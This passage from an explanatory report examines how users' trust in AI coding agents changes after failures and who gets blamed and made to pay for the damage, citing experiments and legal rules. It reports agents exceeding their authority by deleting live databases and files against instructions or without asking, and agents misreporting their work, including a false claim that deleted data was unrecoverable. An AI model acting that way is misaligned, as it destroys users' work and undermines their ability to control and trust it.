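The 36% covers every kind of failure, including some that no permission setting will stop, such as an agent flattering its user or going round in circles. It is therefore less discouraging than it first looks beside the cases of Lemkin, Yue and Crane, who had all relied on written instructions. People tended to suggest changing an agent's permissions when it had exceeded its authority, and to check for themselves when it had misreported its work. That fits Yan's incident reports, in which people moved towards controls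 they could inspect.

Adding a sentence to an instruction file takes a few seconds, but narrowing the agent's permissions may stop it from doing useful work. People who only imagine a failure don't have to give up that work, which may be why permission changes appeal to them more.

After an agent went beyond its task, one participant discarded everything it had done and made the intended fix by hand. They then wrote stricter limits into the agent's instructions and "made it a habit to always review diffs before committing" (a diff lists the changes in a file). They called the failure slightly serious and said they were somewhat likely to delegate again. If this account is accurate, they were still willing to delegate but no longer accepted the agent's summary of its own work, a considerable change in reliance that a rating of willingness alone would not show.

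### Measuring trust before and after

In an experiment, researchers can ask people about their trust just before and just after a failure, whereas surveys depend on people's memories of how they felt. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in a storage area in the other. In each task, it succeeded once and then failed, after which it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

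In the delivery task, average trust rose from 65.3 out of 100 to 76.5 after the success, fell to 57.0 after the failure, and climbed to 65.6 after the apology. The share of the lost trust that came back was

(65.6 − 57.0) / (76.5 − 57.0) = 8.6 / 19.5 = 44%

The result depends heavily on the starting point. Trust fell to 8.3 points below the 65.3 that participants reported before the robot had done anything, then rose by 8.6, a complete recovery from that starting point. The 44% figure is lower because it measures recovery after the apology against the higher trust that participants had after one successful delivery.

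A bigger problem is that every participant received the apology, so nobody knows how much trust would have returned without it. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did include a comparison. In the study, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that refused a call for help halfway through, then came back 30 seconds later. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot had to help someone leave the building first.

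| What the robot did | Trust before the failure | Just after it | Final or post-apology rating | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to deliver, then apologised | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Failed at counting, then apologised | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |
| Refused to help, without explaining | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| Refused to help and explained why | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |

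The firefighting scores are out of 10. The final ones came after the robot had returned and the pair had put out more fires, so they don't measure an apology's effect in the minute after a failure. But players who received no explanation still regained half of their lost trust, which means a 44% recovery isn't good evidence that an apology worked.

The explanation looks very effective in this table, though it didn't reduce the initial fall. It looks less effective on a 20-question trust survey that Webb and colleagues gave players before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 points with it. The researchers count this as further support for explaining because only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two falls differ by about half a point. Perhaps the explanation mostly affected how players felt during the game and did little for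 their overall opinion of the robot.

### How much trust one failure should cost

A fall of 19.5 points after one missed delivery may look like an overreaction. The counting method from earlier, which Ana used to estimate how often her agent would fail, suggests otherwise. Treat the trust score as the chance that the robot will succeed next time, and suppose that participants began as if they had already watched 2.1 attempts, of which 1.37 had succeeded. That gives the starting score of 65.3%. One real success and one real failure then give

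after the success: (1.37 + 1) / (2.1 + 1) = 76.5%

after the failure: (1.37 + 1) / (2.1 + 2) = 57.8%

The figure of 2.1 comes from fitting the rise in trust after the success. With no further adjustment, it predicts the fall to within a point of the 57.0 that Naderi and colleagues measured. Trust scores aren't really probabilities, and such a close match may be luck. Still, people who have seen a robot work only twice have good reason to change their minds a lot after each result.

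A long-standing user has much less reason than a new one to lose trust in an agent after a failure. Someone who has watched 500 of its actions succeed should barely change their estimate of its reliability after one ordinary mistake. This may be part of why the frequent users in the survey were so forgiving. It also means that short experiments with unfamiliar robots probably exaggerate how much a routine error lowers trust in an agent that someone has used for months.

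By the same reasoning, the apology should have changed participants' trust only if it gave them information about the next attempt. Most of the recovery came from how friendly and communicative the robot seemed. Combined ratings of its warmth returned to the high 70s, while ratings of its reliability and competence reached only the low 60s. If an apology makes people trust a robot more but the robot works no better, their trust could be less well calibrated than before.

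### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people overreact to a machine's mistakes. In the first of its five studies, 361 people used details from business students' applications to predict how successful the students had been. Some participants first saw 15 predictions by a statistical model and the true results. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own.

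On average, the model's predictions would have earned $1.78 and the participants' own would have earned $1.38, but people who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, those who saw both sets of predictions were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better.

Participants who had seen no predictions had more confidence in the model (3.04 out of 5) than in their own judgement (2.70). Among those who had seen only the model's predictions, confidence in the model was lower, at 2.49. Seeing their own mistakes had a smaller effect on people's confidence in themselves, and that effect could have been chance. It is sensible to think less of a model after seeing it err, but participants did worse because they didn't hold their own larger errors against themselves in the same way.

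Control appears to weaken this aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), a follow-up with three more studies, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Developers have far more control than that over coding agents, since they can edit a plan or reject a change. This could help explain why developers keep using agents they constantly correct. That control is less reassuring after a permanent deletion, because the developer can't undo it.

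Rejecting the model also created no extra work, because participants had to make their own predictions whichever method they chose. But a developer who stops using an agent has to write the code themselves, and may put up with many mistakes to avoid that.

Longer studies have found that trust in an imperfect tool can rise with use. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, 2025) reports that students' trust in GitHub Copilot rose on average over ten days of use, although incorrect suggestions were one of their main reasons for trusting it less. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) describes a robot experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues in which trust rose over several sessions even though the robot's error rate never changed. Algorithm aversion is well supported as an account of a single choice soon after seeing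 mistakes, but it is a poorer guide to people who have had months to learn which mistakes to expect.

### Competence and integrity

Researchers who study trust repair usually separate failures of competence from failures of integrity. Mistaking Ana's recordings for temporary files is a failure of competence, but an agent that deletes them after she told it not to appears to lack integrity, even if the program dropped her instruction when it condensed the conversation. Users see the broken rule long before they learn the technical cause, if they ever do.

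*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of chatbots, summarises earlier research on what helps restore trust. After a failure of competence, the most effective response is to show that one can identify and fix the problem. Words alone have not fully restored trust after repeated failures, but when robots demonstrably improved, people ended up trusting them more than they had at the beginning.

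Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises as ways to repair trust. According to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), none fully restored trust after three violations, which suggests a "three strikes" limit. Webb and colleagues point out that the violations may have come too close together for trust to recover between them.

Promising to do better after a failure is particularly risky. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which such a promise raised trust more than an explanation did. In another, a robot promised and then failed again, and trust fell further than when the robot had offered no response. Language models apologise readily, and *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) attributes their skill at it to the vast amount of human writing they learned from. An agent's apology is therefore weak evidence that anything has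 changed, and its promise gives little reason to expect better unless someone has also changed the software or the permissions.

### Admitting a mistake

An agent can at least tell its user that something has gone wrong. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve shape puzzles with a robot arm that failed three times. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure. Sometimes the robot carried on as if nothing had happened, and sometimes it apologised, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary. Other times it named the mistake, apologised and, where there was something to fix, fixed it.

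When the robot put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up, people trusted it clearly more if it admitted the failure than if it stayed silent, and a vague admission worked about as well as a precise one. When the robot only froze for 15 seconds, admitting it made no reliable difference, perhaps because many people didn't see the pause as a failure.

If this carries over to agents, a message such as "this command may have removed more than you intended" could be worth showing even when the agent can't work out what happened. In the reports of file misuse described earlier, agents usually carried on without warning the user.

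Letting an agent fix its mistakes on its own is harder to recommend. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe work by Lane and colleagues in which robots that corrected their errors without asking restored more trust than robots that waited for approval. Such corrections are harmless on a puzzle board, but an agent with broad permissions can turn a small error into a large one. The agent at DataTalks.Club deleted the database while cleaning up its own mistake.

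### Whether later failures matter more

The experiments found different effects from repeated failures. In the puzzle study, average trust changed little between the first failure and the third. The study cites work by Nesset and colleagues, who also found the steepest decline after the first failure. But in Naderi and colleagues' experiment, the share of participants who said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two.

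These results are compatible if people form an opinion at the first failure but wait for a second failure before acting on it. Some participants who withdrew in the brick experiment said that two errors in two simple tasks suggested the robot wasn't reliable enough.

The order of failures may also matter. Tabatabaei and colleagues report that a serious failure hurt trust more when it followed a mild one than when it followed another serious one. They think the mild failure had led people to expect that nothing worse would happen. An agent's users often see months of small, fixable errors, so they might be similarly unprepared for it to lose a folder.

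### Experiments with language-model agents

Few experiments have tested trust in agents that carry out tasks with software. In the largest described here, by He and colleagues, 248 people used an agent as a daily assistant for tasks such as booking flights and making online payments. According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people's trust, and how well it matched the agent's performance, depended on the quality of the agent's plan and on how involved people were in carrying it out. Pochampally and colleagues add that people easily misjudged the agent when its plan looked plausible but contained subtle errors. Some agents may therefore keep their users' trust because their failures are hard to notice.

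The students in Pochampally and colleagues' experiment noticed when OpenClaw sent an email without showing it to them first. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 called OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and 14 called it more capable. None refused to use it again. Nine said they would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven said they would use it for many everyday tasks.

The students said they would narrow what they delegated but would still delegate. Wu and colleagues also found that people were more cautious about sharing data after an agent made mistakes. Neither result shows what people later did with their own accounts. The students answered at the end of a 45-minute session, with nothing of their own at risk.

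### Whether trust predicts later access

The brick experiment gives reason to doubt that a trust score predicts how much access someone will grant next. After the second failure, the apology and a short pause, average trust was 61.0 on a 100-point scale, down from 65.2 at the same point in the first task, yet willingness to give the robot another chance fell by 27 percentage points. Either a small drop in trust was enough to make many people refuse, or they were counting failures and paying little attention to how they felt about the robot.

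Trust helped predict choices in the forecasting studies. People who were more confident in the model than in the human usually bet on the model, but when they were equally confident in both, most chose the human. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic view that people are more likely to rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. On that view, a beginner with little trust in an agent might still give it wide access because they have even less confidence in their own ability to use a command line.

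Other influences can outweigh trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because it made false statements, reasoned shallowly and was weak at mathematics. They still relied on it heavily, and relied less on human experts they trusted more. The study attributes this to social factors, which can make AI easier to turn to than a person.

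*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports that some earlier studies identify trust as a main driver of delegation, while others find that people's reported trust does not match how much they rely on AI. The accounts of deadlines and fatigue that Salerno and colleagues heard fit the second view.

Trust probably predicts people's choices best when they choose immediately and both options take the same effort, as in the forecasting studies, and less well for permissions at work. A developer who trusts an agent less after a failure may still leave its settings alone because a deadline is close. Another may trust it as much as before but move the production password out of its reach. The robot and forecasting sessions lasted two hours at most, so they can't show what access people would allow a month later.

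### From foam bricks to lost files

Nobody in these experiments lost anything that mattered to them. Tabatabaei and colleagues write that ethical constraints required every failure to be safe and cause no damage. The worst outcome in their study was a misplaced or missing puzzle piece. Participants in the other studies had to do without a brick, earned a slightly smaller bonus, or saw an unreviewed email go to a test account.

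The available evidence suggests that worse failures do more harm to trust. Puzzle players trusted the robot less after the errors they considered serious than after the pause, and the survey participants were least willing to delegate after an agent bypassed a security control. Losing someone's only copy of their work would probably have a larger effect than any of these failures, but it is impossible to extrapolate from a misplaced puzzle piece how much larger the effect would be or how long it would last.

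Repairing trust may also work differently for agents than for robots. Putting things right is among the most effective ways to regain trust, but while a robot can fetch the missing brick on its next trip, an agent can't record Ana's interviews again. It can only show that it no longer makes such mistakes. That is quick for common errors, but by the earlier calculation it could take tens of thousands of actions without an error for rare ones. After this kind of loss, a change Ana can inspect, such as a folder the agent has no permission to alter, would give her a better reason to delegate again than any run of good behaviour she is likely to see.

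Researchers can't ethically destroy people's files, but they could study users whose agents deleted something important, comparing those who recovered it with those who didn't. Having a usable backup is partly luck, although careful people are more likely to have one. Matching the two groups on their earlier habits and tracking their permission settings for several months would help separate the effect of losing the data from the effect of seeing an agent delete it.

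## Who is held responsible

If Ana's agent has deleted her recordings, it isn't obvious who is at fault. Ana asked it to remove old files and ran it under her own account, but the agent picked the folder, and its makers decided which deletions it could run without asking her to confirm. If the recordings had been online, the hosting service would have decided whether she could undo the deletion. If she had been at work, her employer might have told her to use the agent.

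Causing a loss, deserving blame for it and having to pay for it are separate matters. In a psychological model by Malle and colleagues, people who unintentionally cause harm get more blame if they could and should have prevented it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 199 Americans acting as jurors in cases of harm involving AI. When the model ranked one party as more blameworthy than another, jurors gave that party at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares of fault were shuffled at random. Ana could have made a backup, but people will disagree about whether she should have thought of it before asking the agent to tidy up.

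### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. The term "moral crumple zone" describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but Elish's moral version protects the technology, "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as quoted by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. An Observer column, also called *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France flight and the safety driver of an Uber car.

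Permission prompts could easily get users blamed for actions they didn't fully control. Clicking "Yes" leaves a record that the user approved the action, even if the prompt didn't show what the action would delete. The record makes the user look more in control than they were. Employees are particularly exposed because they gave the approval, even though their employer may have chosen the agent and set the deadline.

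### The case for blaming whoever grants access

On the opposing view, users who give an agent broad access have accepted the risk, since everyone knows that language models make mistakes and an agent can only destroy what it can reach. Users also benefit from the time saved, are often the only people who know which files matter, and are in the best position to keep a copy.

Many people seem to hold humans responsible when an AI misbehaves. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants looked at examples of AI misbehaviour. In every situation, some of them blamed the person using the AI, most commonly for not understanding its limits. "You can always just walk away," one said. Others blamed the programmer or developer, whom they saw as the source of anything the technology does.

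The argument is strong against someone who read a warning, turned off every prompt and kept no backup. It is much weaker against Crane, who by his own account didn't know that the token in his files could delete a database, because people can only accept a risk they have some idea of. Even a user who knowingly accepts the occasional bad edit hasn't obviously accepted the loss of everything. The car rental businesses that used PocketOS hadn't accepted any of these risks.

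The makers also know more about the risk. An ordinary user can learn very little about rare disasters from their own clean record, while a company with millions of sessions can at least try to count them.

### When the agent chose the harmful step

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes five experiments in which a person and an AI contributed to hacking bank accounts. Participants in the UK and US rated the blame each deserved on separate scales from 0 to 100, so both ratings could be high.

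| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack accounts, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told a person to hack accounts, and they did | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked a person for money, and they chose hacking | 94 | 26 |

The second row is closest to Ana's case, since she gave a harmless instruction and the agent chose a harmful way to follow it. Participants blamed the AI more than the user, but they still gave the user, who had asked it to make some money, a rating of 50. They also judged people more harshly than AI for the same choice, giving a person who decided to hack a 94 and an AI that did so a 74.

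In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests. Blame for the user fell significantly, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. The user in this version had also left the AI unsupervised, which one might expect to increase their blame. This weakly suggests that a developer's carelessness matters more to people than a user's failure to supervise an agent, but the experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

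### When nobody knows who made the mistake

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that participants held a person more responsible for a team's error when the person's teammate was an AI rather than a human. In four experiments with 1,801 people, a two-member team at a bank made an error in processing loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The first member was human, and the second was either a human colleague or an AI. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a 100-point scale, and the first member's share was between 7 and 14 points higher when the second was an AI.

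This held even when participants imagined themselves in the job. In one experiment, they assigned themselves 59 points of the responsibility when working with an AI and 48 when working with a colleague, although nothing suggested they had done anything wrong. Participants saw the AI as less free to act than the colleague, which statistically accounted for part of the effect.

The two sets of results are probably compatible, because Carro and Lagnado told participants who chose the hacking, while Nyilasy and colleagues left the cause of the error open. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, offers some support for this reading. In three studies with 628 people, participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. When people can't tell who broke the norm, they may blame the human by default.

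If so, session logs matter a great deal to the user. A developer who can show that the agent found a token and used it without asking is in the position of Carro and Lagnado's user, while one with no log is closer to the loan officer. Nyilasy and colleagues warn employers that pairing an employee with an AI can by itself make the employee look like the main person responsible, and they recommend recording who had the authority to overrule whom.

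### Where blame goes when the AI can't take it

In one of the four cases in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, a shop owner and a restaurant owner share a web server. The shop owner manages it, leaves the files unlabelled and ignores two emails recommending a free backup. The restaurant owner gives an AI the server password and asks it to fix a slow website, without mentioning the other business's data. The AI finds the server full and deletes business data without asking anyone.

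Jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. In at least one of the four cases, 36% of jurors assigned some fault to the AI. In the data loss case, the AI was assigned some fault in 37% of the usable answers. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

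Three jurors show what could happen next. For a different case, about a leaked manuscript, they had given identical first answers.

| | Victim | User | Company | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| Juror A, second answer | 10% | 35% | 55% | – |
| Juror B, second answer | 12% | 41% | 47% | – |
| Juror C, second answer | 25% | 45% | 30% | – |

Juror A moved all of the AI's share of the responsibility to the company. Juror B increased everyone else's share in proportion. Juror C assigned the victim and the user more than the AI had originally held, and assigned little to the company.

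Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user. It happened in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, but that figure includes people like Juror B, who may have been keeping the proportions the same. Leakage went beyond proportional scaling in 27%, and this lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame onto users and victims.

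The experiment treats the user and the victim as different people, but the person who runs a coding agent is often both. All the blame that shifts to the user and the victim then falls on one person. If Juror C's user and victim had been the same person, that person's share of the blame would have risen from 45% to 70%.

Jurors put an average of 41% of the fault for the lost data on the shop owner, who had never used the AI. The researchers had written the case to make the owner about half responsible, so the figure doesn't show how people judge data loss in general. It does suggest that jurors heavily blame victims who ignore advice about backups.

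### Whether approving makes people feel responsible

None of these experiments varied whether the user approved the harmful action, had turned on auto-approve or never saw a prompt. Researchers could easily test this by describing the same deletion to everyone and changing only what the user had clicked. The evidence so far comes from studies of related questions.

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always listed six actions, but for some participants a support system greyed out all but four, two or one of them. They could also reject all the options. The drone crashed in the last emergency whatever they did.

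People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six. They also felt they knew less and had contributed less to the outcome. Having four or six options made people feel no more responsible than having two.

Like the single button in Faas and colleagues' drone study, a permission prompt offers one action and the chance to refuse it. In the study, refusing left the drone in trouble, and participants refused in fewer than 2% of decisions. Refusing a deletion leaves the files where they are, so a prompt should make people feel more responsible than the button did, as long as they believe they can say no. A developer whose task stops at every refusal may not believe that. Faas and colleagues also found that people with a single option made the best decisions, even though they felt less responsible, because the support system was always right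 about which action to offer.

People might also delegate to feel less responsible. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, note that people often hand self-interested decisions to other people for that reason. An AI seems to relieve them of slightly less responsibility than a person would, at least in the eyes of others. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judging someone who had followed selfish advice gave the adviser 37.8 points of responsibility out of 100 if it was human and 35.7 if it was an AI. The gap is tiny, and they punished the person who followed the advice equally in both cases.

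People's accounts of their own responsibility may also be incomplete. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes an experiment in which people reported feeling less in control when working beside a virtual partner than when working alone. An indirect measure, their estimates of the time between their action and its result, suggested that they felt more in control with the partner.

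### Who loses trust when an AI catches a human error

A person can also be held responsible when the AI works perfectly. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 157 people went through a simulated session with a human academic adviser. For about half of them, the adviser failed to notice that a course was invalid. Some advisers then found the mistake in a rule book, some asked an AI to check, and some had an AI that monitored the session automatically. Every participant ended up with a correct timetable.

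Without AI, average trust in the adviser was 84.6 out of 100 when there was no error and 63.9 when there was one. When the adviser asked the AI to check, the figures were 83.3 and 67.3. Using the AI didn't reliably reduce the loss of trust in the adviser, and the AI didn't gain trust for catching the mistake. Trust in the adviser and AI as a team fell on two of three questions.

Kim and colleagues interpret this as responsibility staying with the human, but acknowledge that they measured trust, not responsibility. The AI never made a mistake, so the study can't show who would lose people's trust if the AI had deleted something. It does show that adding an AI check doesn't protect the person whose error it reveals.

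### What people said after real losses

Public reactions to agents' failures have often been harsher on users than these experiments suggest. Crane blamed Cursor and Claude Opus, among others, and also an industry that was connecting agents to live systems too fast. "This isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API," he wrote, according to Mallett. But Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), reports that people online turned against him.

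In the Replit case, by contrast, the chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and the company changed the product. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) notes that the user had set limits and written the key ones in capital letters. Huang calls blaming the agent the obvious critique, then questions it.

Commenters were also hard on the developer who lost 48,218 files in September. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 tasks went well. In the last, the agent cleaned up a test copy containing 614 Windows folders that pointed to the working files. It followed the pointers and deleted the files there, along with the Git data needed to restore them.

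The developer had given a sensible instruction, and many people would have missed the technical trap. Even so, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Reddit users thought the developer had got what they asked for. InternetUA quotes a comment saying that the community's verdict was unanimous and that the developer had ignored basic practice. A bot wrote that comment to summarise more than 1,400 replies, without tallying the opinions in them.

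Online critics may be stricter than experimental participants because they are often developers, who see leaving a backup untested as breaking a norm. Participants who read about a user making a harmless request see no such lapse. People who comment on a disaster are also self-selected, and users who think "that could have been me" may not comment.

### An agent that wrote that it was at fault

In July 2026, an agent accepted the blame before anyone assigned it. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) is based on a developer's Reddit post, so nearly all of it relies on one person's word. While reworking a website, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure by itself.

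The agent ran a Prisma command called `migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's design. The command needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from outdated instructions that left out two tables. Users, reviews and nearly 130 entries disappeared.

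A few minutes later the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. Then it wrote that the database was destroyed, that it was to blame and that it had to tell the developer immediately. The site was a personal project, and the developer could restore most of the data from backups and other sources.

The admission was useful because it came quickly and showed the developer where to look, but it was a very incomplete account of responsibility. The developer had supplied the live database and no separate one for testing. The setup did not limit the agent's role or require approval before a dangerous step. Antipov sees the main cause as a combination of the agent's mistake and this access. An approval prompt might not have helped much, since a command called "diff" sounds read-only.

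### What a confession can establish

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrote, according to Mallett, "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch". The session log shows whether anyone asked for a deletion and which command the agent ran, but it can't confirm the agent's explanation of why it happened. The agent gave that explanation in answer to Crane's question about its reasons. If he had asked how Railway's design contributed, it would probably have produced an equally fluent answer about Railway.

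Agents' statements can also be wrong. Replit's agent wrote that the data was beyond recovery, but a rollback restored it. An agent may also lack the facts it needs to explain a failure. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Anthropic's safety software had automatically switched the session to an older model, which may have contributed to the loss. An agent that blames itself for such a loss may not know about the switch.

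The tone of a confession is a poor guide to how serious the failure was. Another agent wiped a developer's entire profile directory and answered "Sorry, typo", according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. Readers may find this more offensive than the July message, but neither reply shows whether the agent that wrote it is likely to repeat its mistake.

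It is less clear whether an apology shifts blame than whether it repairs trust. *Who's Sorry Now* cites earlier work in which robots that accepted responsibility kept more trust than robots that blamed something external. It also raises the question of what accepting responsibility would mean for a language model. If biased training data caused an error, an apology could name the data, the code or the programmer.

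An AI agent that says "It was my fault" may work against the user, because it invites people to blame the agent, the only party that can't pay. When jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study learned that the AI couldn't pay, they often moved its share to the user or victim. Nobody has tested whether an agent's confession has that effect, but if it does, the maker would benefit from an agent that apologises well.

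### Who has to pay

An agent can't be a defendant or compensate anyone, so the law has to trace its actions to a person or a company. In the US, that usually means asking who was negligent, and the victim's own share of the fault can greatly reduce what they recover. Suppose a loss is worth $100,000 and a jury puts 41% of the fault on the victim, the average in the data loss case. The victim can recover $59,000 under comparative negligence, but nothing under contributory negligence, which bars recovery by anyone with any fault. Some states bar recovery once the victim's share reaches 50%. In one group of 51 jurors who judged the data loss, 17 put the victim's fault between 50% and 70%, which would leave the victim with nothing in those states.

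Jurors rarely adjusted their findings when they learned about such rules. Their answers crossed the relevant threshold in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. One juror lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

Employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes, even when colleagues blame the employee. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total passed the state's 60% threshold for making the employer liable for the full damages. A similar rule for AI would add an agent's share of the fault to that of the company that deployed it. Victims can also sue the organisation directly. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes how families sued the insurer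 UnitedHealth over an algorithm that, according to the families, denied care doctors had approved.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI should be liable for the victim's whole recoverable loss, whatever their share of the blame. This would help a victim whose careless neighbour has no money, but it would do little for Ana, who is both user and victim. It could also leave a slightly careless user paying for someone else's entire loss.

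The EU has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim therefore has to show that the software was defective, but not that its maker was negligent. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them. The rules apply to products released from 9 December 2026, so they don't cover any of the losses described here.

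The directive covers destroyed or corrupted data only for individuals who don't use the data for professional purposes. It would cover family photographs but not PocketOS's reservations. Ana's interviews might be hard to classify, since a thesis is arguably professional work.

Contracts can also divide the cost. A vendor's terms might make a business like PocketOS responsible for everything an agent does in its account. Such a term doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, and under the directive, a maker can't use one to escape its liability to an injured person.
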